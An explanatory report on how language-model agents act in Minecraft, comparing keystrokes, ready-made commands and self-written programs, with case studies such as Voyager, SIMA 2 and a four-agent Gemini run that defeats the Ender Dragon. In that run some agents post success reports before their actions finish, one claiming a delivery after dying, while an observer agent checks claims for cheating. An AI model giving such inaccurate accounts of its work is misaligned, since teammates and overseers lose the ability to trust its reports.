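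An agent can therefore ask for the nearest diamond ore and dig straight towards it, whereas a person has to search caves or dig tunnels to find it. Many public servers ban players who modify the game to see ore through rock.

The Gemini agents that killed the Ender Dragon used another kind of hidden information. According to Faldor and colleagues, the agents inspected the dragon's internal state between attempts, including the number of its current behaviour phase. One of the rules they wrote down was to approach the dragon only while it perches. A person can learn the same rule by watching the dragon land, but the program can read the phase number instead of judging the phase by eye during a fight.

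Other advantages come from precision. To find the stronghold, one agent threw two Eyes of Ender from different places, recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two paths crossed. That point was 43 metres from the portal room. Human players use the same method, with coordinates and directions from a debug screen, but they have to line up the angle by hand.

All this makes comparisons with human play hard to interpret. The team needed 27 hours and 14 minutes, and Faldor and colleagues mention a median of 45 hours for people who finish Minecraft's main story, from the website HowLongToBeat. The four agents took less time, but they spent about 109 player-hours in total and had exact data on every block nearby. People who play for fun also have no reason to hurry, and the record for people who race through a random world is under seven minutes.

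Orak's Minecraft scores have the same problem. The best models crafted six of eight target items, for a score of 75.0, while three human beginners averaged 70.8. The human average is consistent with 17 successes in 24 attempts, so one more success would have produced a tie. The models' programs could also call a ready-made function that mines a named block anywhere within 32 blocks, which a human beginner does not have. The four-point gap is therefore very weak evidence that the models play better than beginners.

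The interface also limits what agents see. Faldor and colleagues' agents saw only the text that their programs returned, and half of the programs ran for longer than 33.5 seconds. A person walking across the Nether sees a lava lake ahead without asking, whereas a program can check for lava at every step only if the agent thought of lava when writing it. The agents' players died 605 times, though the interface is only one possible reason.

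Researchers who want a fairer comparison can filter the data before it reaches the model. Mineflayer has a function that tests whether a block is in the character's line of sight, and a harness could drop every block that fails the test. Some text interfaces already withhold information this way. The list and the grid for Craftax both hide squares that are too dark to see. In Orak's Pokémon Red, the emulator's memory holds detailed map data, but the map in the prompt shows a question mark for every square the player has not explored.

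## Actions: keystrokes, ready-made commands and self-written programs

White and colleagues describe three levels at which software has acted in Minecraft. An agent can press keys and move the mouse, as people do. It can write a program that uses Mineflayer's functions, for instance to walk to a coordinate. Or it can call a ready-made command that carries out a whole task. Their example, giving four oak logs to a player named randy, is simple enough to write out at every level.

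### Four oak logs, three ways

A player with a keyboard and mouse first has to spot randy on the screen. With Minecraft's standard controls, the handover then goes roughly like this:

1. Move the mouse until randy is in the middle of the view.
2. Hold W to walk, and press the space bar to jump onto any block in the way.
3. Release W a step or two from randy.
4. Press the number key for the slot that holds the oak logs.
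5. Press Q four times, which throws one log each time.

If the logs are not in one of the nine slots along the bottom of the screen, the player also has to open the inventory and move them there. Minecraft updates its world 20 times a second, so a controller that chose keys at every update would make 200 choices in a ten-second handover.

In MINDcraft, the model writes one line:

```
!givePlayer("randy", "oak_log", 4)
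```

The model chooses a command and three arguments. The function behind the command finds randy, walks there and drops the logs.

A Mineflayer program for the same errand could look like this:

```javascript
const randy = bot.players["randy"]?.entity;
if (!randy) throw new Error("randy is out of range");

const oakLog = bot.registry.itemsByName.oak_log.id;
if (bot.inventory.count(oakLog) < 4) {
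    throw new Error("fewer than 4 oak logs");
}

await bot.pathfinder.goto(new GoalFollow(randy, 2));
await bot.lookAt(randy.position.offset(0, 1, 0));
await bot.toss(oakLog, null, 4);
```

PrismarineJS's *FAQ* recommends bot.toss() for dropping items. According to *inventory items*, Tessl's reference page on Mineflayer, the function needs the item's type ID, so the program first looks up the ID for "oak_log". Each "await" makes the program wait until a step has finished. Without the "await" before the walk, the character would throw the logs while still walking.

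| | Keystrokes | !givePlayer | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's decisions | Up to 200 in ten seconds | One call with three arguments | About ten lines of code |
| What the level can express | Anything a human player can do | One kind of handover | Anything Mineflayer supports, with loops and conditions |
| Typical errors | Misreading the screen, overshooting, picking the wrong slot | A wrong name or argument, or a command that does not suit the situation | Bugs, invented functions, results that nobody checks |
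| What the designers have already solved | Turning the model's text into key presses | Finding the player, the route, the item, the drop and a check on receipt | Exact positions, the route and the handling of items |

The check on receipt is easy to overlook. A thrown item lies on the ground until someone walks over it, and the program above ends before anyone has. MINDcraft's command waits and checks who picks the item up. In one transcript, Andy calls it to give Jill four oak planks, and it returns a message that Andy reached Jill and dropped the planks but Jill never received them. Andy then gives Jill two books, which do arrive. Andy's inventory afterwards lists six planks, as many as before, so Andy's character had probably picked its own planks up again. The command could not prevent this, but it detected that the planks had not reached Jill. Someone writing the program from scratch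 would have to anticipate the problem and add several lines to detect it.

The levels also differ in how soon an agent can correct a mistake. An agent that sends keystrokes can see in the next frame that it has drifted left. An agent that uses a command gets a reply when the command ends, and one that runs a program sees only what the code prints. An agent that acts through long programs therefore makes few decisions, but each one controls its character for longer.

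### Playing with keys and a mouse

Language models need more than text to learn to play with a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional games as a person would. It receives 720p video frames and no hidden game data. It outputs text in a fixed format, which ordinary software converts into key presses (from a set of 96 keys), mouse clicks and small mouse movements. The agent writes several actions at a time, so it does not need a separate model call for each key press.

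The researchers started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, because a slow one would react too late. They trained it mostly on recordings of people playing. In some sessions, one person watched and gave instructions while another carried them out, so each instruction came before the key presses it led to. Gemini Pro, a larger model, then added written reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of recordings. Finally, the agent practised tasks and received a reward when it completed them.

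Without this training, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the tasks in the ten training environments and Gemini Pro in 7.0%, although the team had put considerable effort into prompts that explained the output format. Gemini can describe how to chop down a tree, but it evidently could not judge how far to move the mouse to face one. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Minecraft was not among the training games, so the researchers used it to test whether the skill carries over. They chose 50 combat, gathering and crafting tasks from MineDojo, a Minecraft benchmark, and ran each from 15 different starting situations. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 tasks from at least one starting situation. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2's success rate across all runs could be lower than 52%, because an agent can complete a task from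 one starting situation and fail from the others.

People who had never played Minecraft succeeded in about 19% of first attempts on 16 of these tasks. SIMA Team warns against reading much into a comparison with the agent. The people more often ran out of time, while the agent more often searched in the wrong places. SIMA 2 remained weak at fighting in its training games. To hunt a deer in the Viking game Valheim, for example, a player has to crouch, approach from downwind, strike quickly, and chase the deer if it bolts.

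The training also left SIMA 2 scoring 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. SIMA Team considers these losses modest. An agent that uses commands or programs avoids them because its model needs no retraining.

The levels can also work together. In another experiment, Gemini Pro received the recent video at intervals and sent SIMA 2 instructions in plain language. Together they built a campfire from a diagram. SIMA 2 served Gemini Pro much like a command library, but one that accepts any sentence, so an instruction such as "give randy four oak logs" would need no function written in advance. However, SIMA 2 might misinterpret the instruction or fail to throw the logs correctly, and Gemini Pro would have to detect the error in the video.

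### MINDcraft's 47 commands

MINDcraft's designers had to decide in advance which errands an agent would need. Sorted by purpose, their list looks like this:

| Purpose | Commands | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | 14 | !inventory, !viewChest, !getBlueprint |
| Moving and remembering places | 10 | !goToPlayer, !followPlayer, !rememberHere |
| Handling items | 10 | !collectBlocks, !smeltItem, !putInChest |
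| Placing, using and fighting | 4 | !placeHere, !activate, !attack |
| Conversations | 2 | !startConversation, !endConversation |
| Controlling the agent itself | 6 | !goal, !setMode, !stop |
| Writing code | 1 | !newAction |

Most actions bundle several steps. !collectBlocks finds the nearest blocks of a type, walks to them, breaks them and picks up what drops. !goToBed finds a bed and sleeps in it. No command turns the character's head or makes it jump, because the functions do this when needed.

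A fixed list also has gaps. None of the commands catches a fish or milks a cow, although a cake needs milk. In the cooking tasks, a chest in the test world supplies the milk, so the agent doesn't need a milking command. In an ordinary world, it would need an action that isn't on the list to milk a cow.

Building with ready-made commands also takes many calls. !placeHere puts down one block at the character's position, and its documentation includes a warning not to use it for whole structures. In the construction transcript with thirty missing blocks, the agent uses it anyway, calling !goToCoordinates and then !placeHere. Finishing the level this way would take sixty calls, not counting any checks. A program could loop through the list of coordinates instead.

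For such cases, MINDcraft provides !newAction, whose single argument is a plain-language description of what the agent wants to do. The harness passes this description to the model in a different prompt, with instructions to write JavaScript and documentation of the available functions. The harness runs the code and returns the output. The model then either writes another block of code to fix what went wrong or replies in ordinary words, which ends the coding. Much of the prompt consists of rules to prevent particular mistakes, such as a ban on MINDcraft commands inside the code and a requirement to use "await" with every function that takes time.

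An agent that writes its own program has to describe the job well and then code it correctly. For some jobs this is needless effort. The worked example for construction tasks in MINDcraft's prompt shows an agent using !newAction to place a single door, which it could have done with two ordinary commands. A model that follows the example may write a new program for every block instead of placing many blocks with one loop.

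An agent can still do well with a good list of commands. One of the other two dragon kills of 2026 used ready-made tools throughout. A weaker model may even do better with a list, because writing code exposes it to many more kinds of error. Experiments with Voyager, an agent from 2023, indicate how much the quality of the model's programming matters.

### Voyager: keeping the programs that work

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 write Mineflayer programs and stored the successful ones for later use. Earlier researchers had already used a language model to write code for Minecraft characters, but with a person guiding it. Voyager chose its own tasks. Its harness repeated the following steps:

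1. GPT-4 receives the agent's state and the lists of completed and failed tasks, and proposes the next task. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.
2. The harness searches the stored programs, known as skills, for the five whose descriptions best fit the situation. It compares embeddings, as MINDcraft does with its worked examples.
3. GPT-4 writes a program, which may call the stored ones.
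4. The harness runs the program and collects error messages and the progress reports that the program writes to the chat.
5. A separate call to GPT-4 judges from the agent's state whether the task is complete, and otherwise suggests what to change.
6. If the task is not complete, GPT-4 revises the program. After four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task. A successful program goes into the library with a short description.

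The feedback in step 4 consists of error messages from the software and messages from the game. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe", and the run stopped with an error saying that no such item exists. Players can make an axe from acacia planks, but its name in the game is "wooden axe", which the next version of the program used. A message from the game might say that the agent needs two more planks before it can make sticks. This is more useful than the full recipe that MINDcraft's Jill received when her stew failed.

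The self-check in step 5 works only with text, such as the inventory. Rotten flesh counts as evidence that the agent has killed a zombie, because zombies drop it. The check sometimes failed, for instance when it did not accept string as evidence of a dead spider. The curriculum's prompt also rules out building and planting, because confirming the result would require someone to look at the screen. Voyager did build a house and a Nether portal when people looked at the structures and wrote the criticism themselves.

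Wang and colleagues wrote functions for exploring, mining, crafting, placing, smelting, fighting and using chests, and told GPT-4 to use these instead of the Mineflayer library's more basic ones. Their craftItem function finds a crafting table within 32 blocks, walks to it and looks up the recipe. They also let the character keep its items when it died. GPT-4 still made mistakes, such as using cobblestone as fuel or calling functions that did not exist.

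In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. It made wooden tools after 6 rounds on average, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, a general agent that breaks a goal into smaller ones. Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager with agents that play by keyboard and mouse. They considered such a comparison unfair because Mineflayer already handles much of what those agents have to learn.

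The Voyager paper also reports results with parts of the system removed or changed one at a time. With tasks in random order, the agent found 93% fewer items, because many tasks came before it had the tools for them. Without the self-check, it found 73% fewer. With GPT-3.5 writing the programs, it found fewer than a fifth as many items as with GPT-4. An interface that works well for one model can therefore be nearly useless for another.

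The benefit of the stored programs is harder to see. Without the library, Voyager reached stone tools about as quickly and iron tools somewhat later, and tended to stop making progress towards the end. It made diamond tools in none of three runs, compared with one of three with the library, a difference that could easily be chance. In a further test that gives better evidence, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had not done before. It had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 rounds per attempt.

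| Task | Rounds with the library | Rounds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, so the stored programs mainly saved it time. AutoGPT, another agent, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

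### Four Gemini agents and plain Mineflayer

By October 2026, a model could do much of the work that Voyager's harness had done. For the run that ended with the Ender Dragon's death, Faldor and colleagues gave their four Gemini 4 Argon agents unmodified versions of Mineflayer and its pathfinder plugin, with no added functions, curriculum or stored skills.

The agents' instructions about the game were one paragraph long. They set the goal of defeating the dragon from the world's starting point, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and let the agents divide the work themselves. A short note listed the team members. Faldor and colleagues also gave the agents the more general instructions they use in every environment, which were to check the result of each action, build reusable tools, write lessons into a shared memory and report honestly. These instructions partly overlap with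 Voyager's self-check and skill library, but Voyager's harness made checking and saving compulsory, while these agents had to decide for themselves what was worth checking or keeping.

Each agent ran on its own cloud machine with the tools it would have for software work, including a code workspace, web search and a memory. To play, it sent a JavaScript program to its character and waited for the output, by default for up to 60 seconds. Programs could not start other processes or write files. None used a server command or made a network request, but agents may have looked things up with their separate search tool.

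A fifth agent, the Observer, followed the game without playing. It checked the players' claims against the server's records and watched for cheating, but found none. The researchers could stop the run at any time but did not intervene.

| Up to the dragon's defeat | |
|---|---|
| Time | 27 hours 14 minutes |
| Programs | 2,783 |
| Programs that ended in an error | 22% |
| Model calls | about 24,000 |
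| Chat messages | 229 |
| Deaths | 605 |
| Cost at the introductory list price | about $520 |

At the standard price the run would have cost about $1,040. The agents averaged between eight and nine model calls per program, presumably because they also used calls to read results, plan and keep notes. Each player had a program running for only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, its character depended on whatever earlier code was still active, while monsters could still attack.

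About 610 programs (22%) ended in an error, but the share that failed at their task may be higher or lower. A program may collect ten logs before it fails on the eleventh, and its error message may help the agent fix the next program. Programs can also finish without an error and achieve nothing.

### Tools the agents wrote for themselves

Programs could store values in JavaScript's global object for later programs to use. The agents stored 146 pieces of data and code this way, including 42 helper functions. Some of these functions counted items or made the character walk for a set time. The agents had to write their own background loop to keep a character afloat in water, whereas MINDcraft's developers supply similar automatic modes.

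Nineteen minutes into the run, the agent gyldenia warned the other agents about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix appears in 655 programs, nearly a quarter of the total, and all four agents used it. In MINDcraft, a developer would have fixed the problem once, inside !craftRecipe, and no agent would have encountered it.

The most widely used tool dealt with a problem that the interface itself caused. When a program reached its time limit, the agent got control back, but parts of the old program could continue to run. A character might then receive orders from two programs, one walking it to a cave and the other back to the village. The agents' solution was a counter that made old code stop itself, and 1,519 programs refer to it. In outline, such a counter needs only three lines at the start of each program:

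```javascript
global.run = (global.run || 0) + 1;
const myRun = global.run;
const isCancelled = () => global.run !== myRun;
```

Every new program raises the shared number by one. An older program's number is then out of date, so any of its loops that tests isCancelled() on each pass will end. This works only if every long loop includes the test, so an agent that forgets it can still end up with two programs steering one character.

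### Finding the stronghold

The search for the stronghold is a good example of what a program can express and a list of commands usually cannot. The agent janesick needed the point where the flight paths of two Eyes of Ender cross. Seen from above, each path is a straight line from a starting point P in a direction U. The program looks for the distances t₁ and t₂ at which both lines reach the same place:

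P₁ + t₁U₁ = P₂ + t₂U₂

Each point has an x and a z coordinate, so this gives two equations for two unknowns. With Δ = P₂ − P₁, the first distance is

t₁ = (Δₓ U₂z − Δz U₂ₓ) / (U₁ₓ U₂z − U₁z U₂ₓ)

If the lines are parallel, the denominator is zero and there is no single crossing point. The program checks for this before it divides.

The first throw started at x = 17.5, z = −164.5, and the eye flew in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The lines crossed about 1,280 metres along this path, at x = 432, z = −1376. At that distance, a one-degree error in direction moves the line sideways by about 22 metres, so the program recorded each eye's position to four decimal places. The crossing point was close enough to find the portal room.

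MINDcraft has no command for finding a stronghold, and its designers would have had to foresee the need for one. A !findStronghold command would have been simpler and more reliable to use, but it would have solved the problem for the agent. Without one, janesick had to recall the method, turn it into code and interpret the result.

### Dividing the work

The agents had no assigned roles. Ten minutes after the first program, janesick used the game's chat to propose a division of labour. Within a minute auratian answered with a different plan, and gyldenia agreed. From then on, gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint; bulicame, the fourth agent, dug for diamonds; janesick smelted iron and made tools; and auratian prepared the portal to the Nether. They lit the portal after 1 hour and 42 minutes.

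The chat was fairly quiet after that, averaging one message every seven minutes over the whole run. The agents also recorded the locations of chests, portals and dangers in their shared notes, which suited information a teammate might need hours later. Chat was better for urgent messages, although a message reached a teammate's model only with the output of the teammate's next program.

The agents lost the most material in the Nether. Three agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, too low for an Enderman to enter, and collected 15 pearls in a shared chest. They needed more than six hours to bring blaze powder home, and janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions of it. A fireball from a ghast, a flying monster, later destroyed a pile of dropped items. Auratian then posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a way to avoid it.

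They nearly lost the Eyes of Ender too. While carrying all twelve to the stronghold, auratian drowned eight metres from bulicame. Both auratian and janesick sent bulicame the exact position of the eyes and the time they would disappear, and bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes left. The portal to the End was open after 13 hours and 17 minutes.

Some of the messages were false. A program can include a line that announces success, and unless the code checks first, that line runs even if the action hasn't succeeded. This happened to auratian, who withdrew the announcement two minutes later and blamed "an unguarded script branch". In another case, janesick reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder one second after burning to death, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. When an agent writes its report into the same program as the action,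 before the action has finished, the report is a prediction, and teammates can't tell this from the message alone.

### Fourteen hours with the dragon

The agents spent about half the run fighting the dragon in the End, where it killed them 69 times. When the dragon got stuck, they left so that the game would unload the area and reset it. The quickest way out was to jump into the void below the island, die and reappear at their beds in the Overworld. All four did this within six minutes, 17 and a half hours into the run. Some of the 605 deaths were therefore deliberate, though Faldor and colleagues attribute most to monsters.

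After about 21 hours, auratian pointed out that the crystals on the pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. The agents had no suitable pickaxe to hand, but auratian found that a player could stack dirt next to a pillar to climb it, break the crystal with a punch and dig back down by hand. Over the next 4 hours and 40 minutes the team destroyed all ten crystals, of which gyldenia broke six. Thirty-nine minutes later bulicame, who had 2.5 of 20 health points left, struck the blow that killed the dragon.

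Every guide to the fight explains the crystals, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini 4 Argon knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer from its training data. Yet the team spent more than seven hours in and out of the End before it acted on this knowledge. The model may well have been able to answer a direct question about the crystals from the start, but during the fight it had to connect what it knew with a health figure that kept returning to its maximum.

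Faldor and colleagues list prior knowledge as one limit of their run, which cannot show how such agents would cope with a game they had never encountered. The agents also played on Easy, where hunger cannot kill a player. The server restarted six times, resuming from its latest save, and this interrupted play for about 20 minutes in total.

The researchers describe a single run, the first they launched, so the agents' success rate is unknown. A team that wins only one game in three would still produce this result a third of the time. A few more runs, at about $520 each, would give a much better estimate.

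## Malformed and impossible calls

The Gemini agents killed the dragon even though more than a fifth of their programs ended in an error. Agents that use ready-made commands have less code to get wrong, but their calls fail too. The software cannot read a malformed call or match it to a tool, for instance because the command's name is wrong. An impossible call is well formed, but the game cannot carry it out in its current state, as when Jill tried to make a stew without a brown mushroom. An agent can also write a valid command that runs without error but has an unintended effect or no effect.

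| Fault | Example | Kind of call |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable text | !craftRecipe("bread, 1), with a quotation mark missing | Malformed |
| Unknown name | !craftItem, where MINDcraft has only !craftRecipe | Malformed |
| Wrong argument order or type | !givePlayer("oak_planks", 2, "Andy_0") | Malformed |
| Misunderstood meaning | !craftRecipe("stick", 3) to get three sticks | Well formed and often possible |
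| Unmet precondition | Crafting a stew without a mushroom | Impossible |
| No effect | Dropping planks that the teammate never receives | Well formed and possible |

As before, an action a turns the state s into s′. Let pre(a, s) be true if the game can carry out a in state s, and let eff(a, s, s′) be true if a had its documented effect. A call is impossible if pre is false. If pre is true and eff is false, the call had no effect. If both are true but s′ is not the state the agent was trying to reach, the agent misunderstood the command.

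### Text, names and arguments

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of output that the software could not parse, from a test in which agents query a database. Asked how many medals the United States had won, the model replied with the name of a table column without looking anything up. It then invented two more questions from the user and answered those too. White and colleagues give no clear example from Minecraft, but MINDcraft's cooking prompt prohibits similar behaviour: the agent must not pretend to be someone else or write the label that marks a teammate's message.

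Minecraft's names can lead to errors even when a model spells them correctly. A potato in the inventory is a "potato", but the crop in the ground is a block called "potatoes", so one of the cooking recipes includes a reminder to search for "potatoes". In the transcript about the carrot on a stick, Andy needs sticks and calls !collectBlocks("stick", 3), but sticks are items, not blocks. A type check would accept the call because "stick" is a string, as the command requires. To find the mistake, the harness has to check the name against a list of blocks.

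Type checking can catch the misordered !givePlayer call in the table, which Jill wrote in a bookshelf task. The command takes a player, an item and a number, so the 2 in second place has the wrong type. If Jill had swapped only the player and the item, which are both text, the types would have matched and the harness would have looked for a player called oak_planks.

Jill's next command, `!givePlayer("Andy_0", "oak_planks", 4)`, has the arguments in the right order. It is still a mistake, because Jill has only two planks and has just asked Andy for four.

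### Correct commands for the wrong purpose

Jill seems to have used the command for giving items to try to receive them. Andy then reports having six planks. Andy had four in White and colleagues' other bookshelf transcript, so if both runs began with the same items, Jill gave away its only two planks.

Andy makes the same mistake later in the run. After giving Jill two books, it finds that it cannot craft the bookshelf without them and writes that it will ask Jill for three books. It then issues the command `!givePlayer("Andy_0", "book", 3)`, which makes Andy both the giver and the recipient.

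The interface may be partly responsible. MINDcraft has no command for requesting an item, so an agent has to ask in plain words, but it is also prompted to use commands immediately. A model that follows this instruction may pick the command closest to a request. Adding a !requestItem command would give it a better option, and the harness could also reject calls in which an agent gives an item to itself.

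Counts also cause confusion, because !craftRecipe counts runs of the recipe, not items. After failing to collect sticks, Andy calls !craftRecipe("stick", 3). A fishing rod takes three sticks, and one run makes four from two planks, but this call makes twelve from six. An agent with only two planks could get an error from this call even though it has enough for the rod's sticks. Something similar may have happened in the other bookshelf run, where Jill wanted six planks and called !collectBlocks("oak_log", 6), although two logs would have been enough.

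Teammates can also misunderstand commands, because they read them as chat without seeing the result. In one cooking run, Andy asks Bob for bread, and Bob replies only with !craftRecipe("bread", 1). Andy's model answers "Great, now give me the bread" before it has any evidence that Bob has made some, though the bread does arrive in this case.

A failed call can even deliver its message when teammates read commands as chat. The game refused the !startConversation call containing Andy's demand for the bread, as it had refused Jill's after the stew. Both teammates responded anyway, probably because they received the whole line as ordinary text. Since the message gets through despite the error, the agent has little reason to change its habit.

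### Silent failures

A silent failure is a call that does not have its intended effect and gives the agent no sign of this. When Andy dropped the planks for Jill, the failure would have been silent if !givePlayer did not check whether she received them. Andy's model got the message "Failed to give oak_planks" but did not try again or look for the planks. It went on to hand over the books, so the planks and the books ended up with different agents.

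To detect a silent failure, a harness has to check whether the action's expected effects (eff) hold afterward. It can compare the inventory before and after crafting, or look up the block at the chosen coordinates after building. Each command needs its own test, and some are difficult to get right. Smelting takes time, so a check straight after the call may come before it finishes. An inventory check can also give a false positive if a teammate hands the agent bread just as its own attempt to make bread fails.

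The same problem exists outside games. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes Outcome Monitors, a method Panthi and Abdelfattah developed for results that arrive in the expected format but break a stated condition. The software leaves the result unchanged and adds a note naming the broken condition and the tools available for recovery. The agent then decides what to do.

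If an agent announces an action without calling it, the harness receives only speech and cannot return an error message. White and colleagues present a run with four agents as an ideal case of collaboration, but it contains two examples of this. Bob tells Jill that it will keep an eye on Sally's progress but includes no command. Jill replies that it will check in with Sally, also without a command, and reaches Sally only on its next turn, when it calls !startConversation.

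The delay was short because Bob happened to answer. After a reply without a command, MINDcraft's agent normally waits for the next message, so two agents that each expect the other to act could both stand still. A harness could search for phrases such as "I'll" in replies that contain no command, but it would also flag Bob's statement that it will hold onto the rabbit stew, which requires no action.

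### How errors add up

The cooking runs in White and colleagues' dataset average about 30 steps. Suppose that each step is a call, that 98% of calls are valid, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance that all 30 calls succeed is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55%. For a building task of 110 steps it is 11%. If the agent can retry each failed call once, and the retry is independent too, a call fails for good only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time. The chance for 30 calls then rises to 99%.

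Retries therefore seem to solve the problem, but the calculation assumes that the agent notices every error and that its second attempt is as good as any other. Let e be the chance that a call goes wrong, d the chance that the agent notices, and r the chance that the retry also fails. All n calls succeed with probability

P = [1 − e(1 − d(1 − r))]ⁿ

With e = 0.02 and n = 30, this gives:

| Errors the agent notices (d) | Retries that fail (r) | Chance that all 30 calls succeed |
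|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55% |
| All | 2% | 99% |
| All | 50% | 74% |
| Half | 2% | 74% |
| Half | 50% | 64% |

Making half the errors silent does as much harm as making half the retries fail. These rates are only illustrations, because White and colleagues do not report how many calls fail. But a model that has misunderstood a command will probably misunderstand it again on the retry, so 2% looks optimistic for r.

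The assumption that errors are fatal is too pessimistic. Jill's first attempt at the stew failed, but the stew still got made. Many errors waste only a few seconds or some planks. Assuming that calls are independent can also make the estimate too low. Suppose that half of all runs have no errors because they use only commands the model knows well, and the other half have 96% valid calls. The average is still 98%, but the chance of 30 valid calls rises to 65% because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

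### Schemas and tolerant matching

A harness can prevent most malformed calls through constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each it computes a probability p(t) for every token t in its vocabulary. The software works out which tokens could continue a valid call and removes the others. For an allowed token, the new probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u)

where the sum runs over all allowed tokens u. If the schema lists the players, the model can complete a player's name only with one that exists.

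The schema can rule out more impossible calls if the harness rebuilds it for each agent. Leaving Andy's own name out of Andy's list would have prevented it from giving books to itself. Listing only the items a character can currently craft would have prevented Jill's first attempt at the stew. But the reply to that attempt listed the stew's ingredients, and the model then went to find a mushroom. With the shorter list, it would have had to learn the ingredients some other way.

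Constrained decoding can also hide a model's misunderstandings. A model trying to get books might attempt to call !askPlayer, which doesn't exist. Without constraints, the harness could return an error, but constrained decoding forces the model to choose an existing command, perhaps !givePlayer. That call is valid but still wrong, and the harness no longer gets the error that would have been the clearest sign of the misunderstanding.

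Tolerant matching instead repairs calls after the model has written them. The harness could accept "potato" where it needs "potatoes", or treat !craftItem as another name for !craftRecipe. It could also reorder Jill's arguments, since only one is a number and only one is a player's name. But that repair would have helped Jill give away planks it needed, whereas after an error the model could at least reconsider.

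Misspelt names can be ambiguous too. "Col" is one letter away from both "coal" and "cod", which are different items in Minecraft. A well-designed harness would repair only unambiguous names and report the change in its reply, so that the model can correct a wrong guess.

### Error messages and examples

A schema cannot prevent every impossible call, so the reply the agent gets after one matters a great deal. When an agent calls !startConversation during a conversation, MINDcraft's reply includes the instruction "Don't use this command to talk to them." but leaves out that the agent can write its message without a command. When Andy tried to give itself books, a helpful reply would have been "You cannot give items to yourself. To ask Jill_0 for books, write to Jill_0."

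Worked examples can prevent mistakes, and Llama 3.3 70B completed fewer crafting tasks without them, but they need careful checking. In MINDcraft's crafting example, the agent has ten oak logs and its teammate, philips, has ten stones. The agent offers to give philips "the stones", which the agent does not have, and calls !givePlayer("playername", "stone", 10). A model could learn from this example to make an impossible call with a placeholder as the recipient.

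### Training on successful runs

White and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on runs by the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model made 1,645 crafting attempts, and they kept the 158 that succeeded. They turned each step into a training example, with the prompt and conversation as input and the agent's reply as the answer to imitate. They trained separately on cooking and construction, and tested on different recipes and blueprints from those used in training.

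| Task | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B after training | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Cooking | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Construction | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The experiment cannot show whether the small model's large rise on crafting, from 0.00 to 0.28, came from learning to write commands correctly. Successful runs contain correct commands, but also sensible plans, requests for missing items and recoveries from errors, and the model could have learned any of these. White and colleagues do not report how many malformed calls it made before or after training.

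The comparison with the larger model suggests that format explains only part of the result. Llama 3.3 70B produced the commands that the small model copied, yet it scored lower on crafting. Keeping only successful runs may have passed on the larger model's better habits without many of its worse ones, though chance may explain part of the gap. But a run can succeed despite several failed calls, and the small model is then trained to imitate those calls too.

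A simple way to isolate the effect of format would be to run the untrained 8B model with constrained decoding, so that all its calls are well formed. If it still scored zero, training must have taught the model something besides the format.

### Renaming the tools

A trained model that writes every command correctly may have learned only that certain words tend to follow certain situations. Gu and colleagues tested this by renaming the actions while keeping the tasks, the actions' effects and their written descriptions the same. They replaced the names with synonyms in one version, so that "go to" became "navigate to", and with meaningless symbols in another. A model that understands the descriptions should do about as well as before.

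They used 16 environments from two test suites, AgentBench and AgentGym, which include household tasks, online shopping, databases and a crafting game. Some of the models had received training on recorded runs with the original names. For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues trained four models themselves and could compare each with its untrained version. These are the success rates in ALFWorld, a household environment in text, before and after training:

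| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.5% → 30.5% | 7% → 10.5% | 5% → 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.5% → 46% | 25% → 31.5% | 27% → 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% → 51% | 47% → 36.5% | 52% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50.5% → 55% | 49% → 44% | 45% → 36% |

Training improved all four models' performance with the original names but worsened it with the symbols. An ordinary benchmark, which tests only the original names, would have missed the decline.

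The models also failed to correct themselves. After "go to" was renamed "navigate to", a trained agent wrote "go to desk 1". The environment rejected this and named the right command, but the agent next wrote "go to drawer 1". This is strong evidence against treating a retry as independent of the failed attempt. Untrained models almost never used the old names in ALFWorld.

In a further test, both names worked, and Gu and colleagues counted how often agents chose each one. For K tasks, with n_old and n_new uses of the two names in a task, their measure is

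IR = exp[(1/K) Σ log((n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1))]

A value of 1 means no preference. Each test was run twice, with the names in a different order, in case models favour whichever comes first. In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, the trained model AgentLM 13B scored 15.5, while the untrained GPT-3.5 scored 0.96.

The measure doesn't explain every drop in score. In AgentBench's shopping environment, replacing names with synonyms cut the mid-sized AgentLM model's score from 61.2 to 4.4, and replacing them with symbols cut it to 3.1. But the model showed no preference for the old names when both were available. Symbols can also make a task harder for a model without this training. GPT-5 mini's score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols in the same environment.

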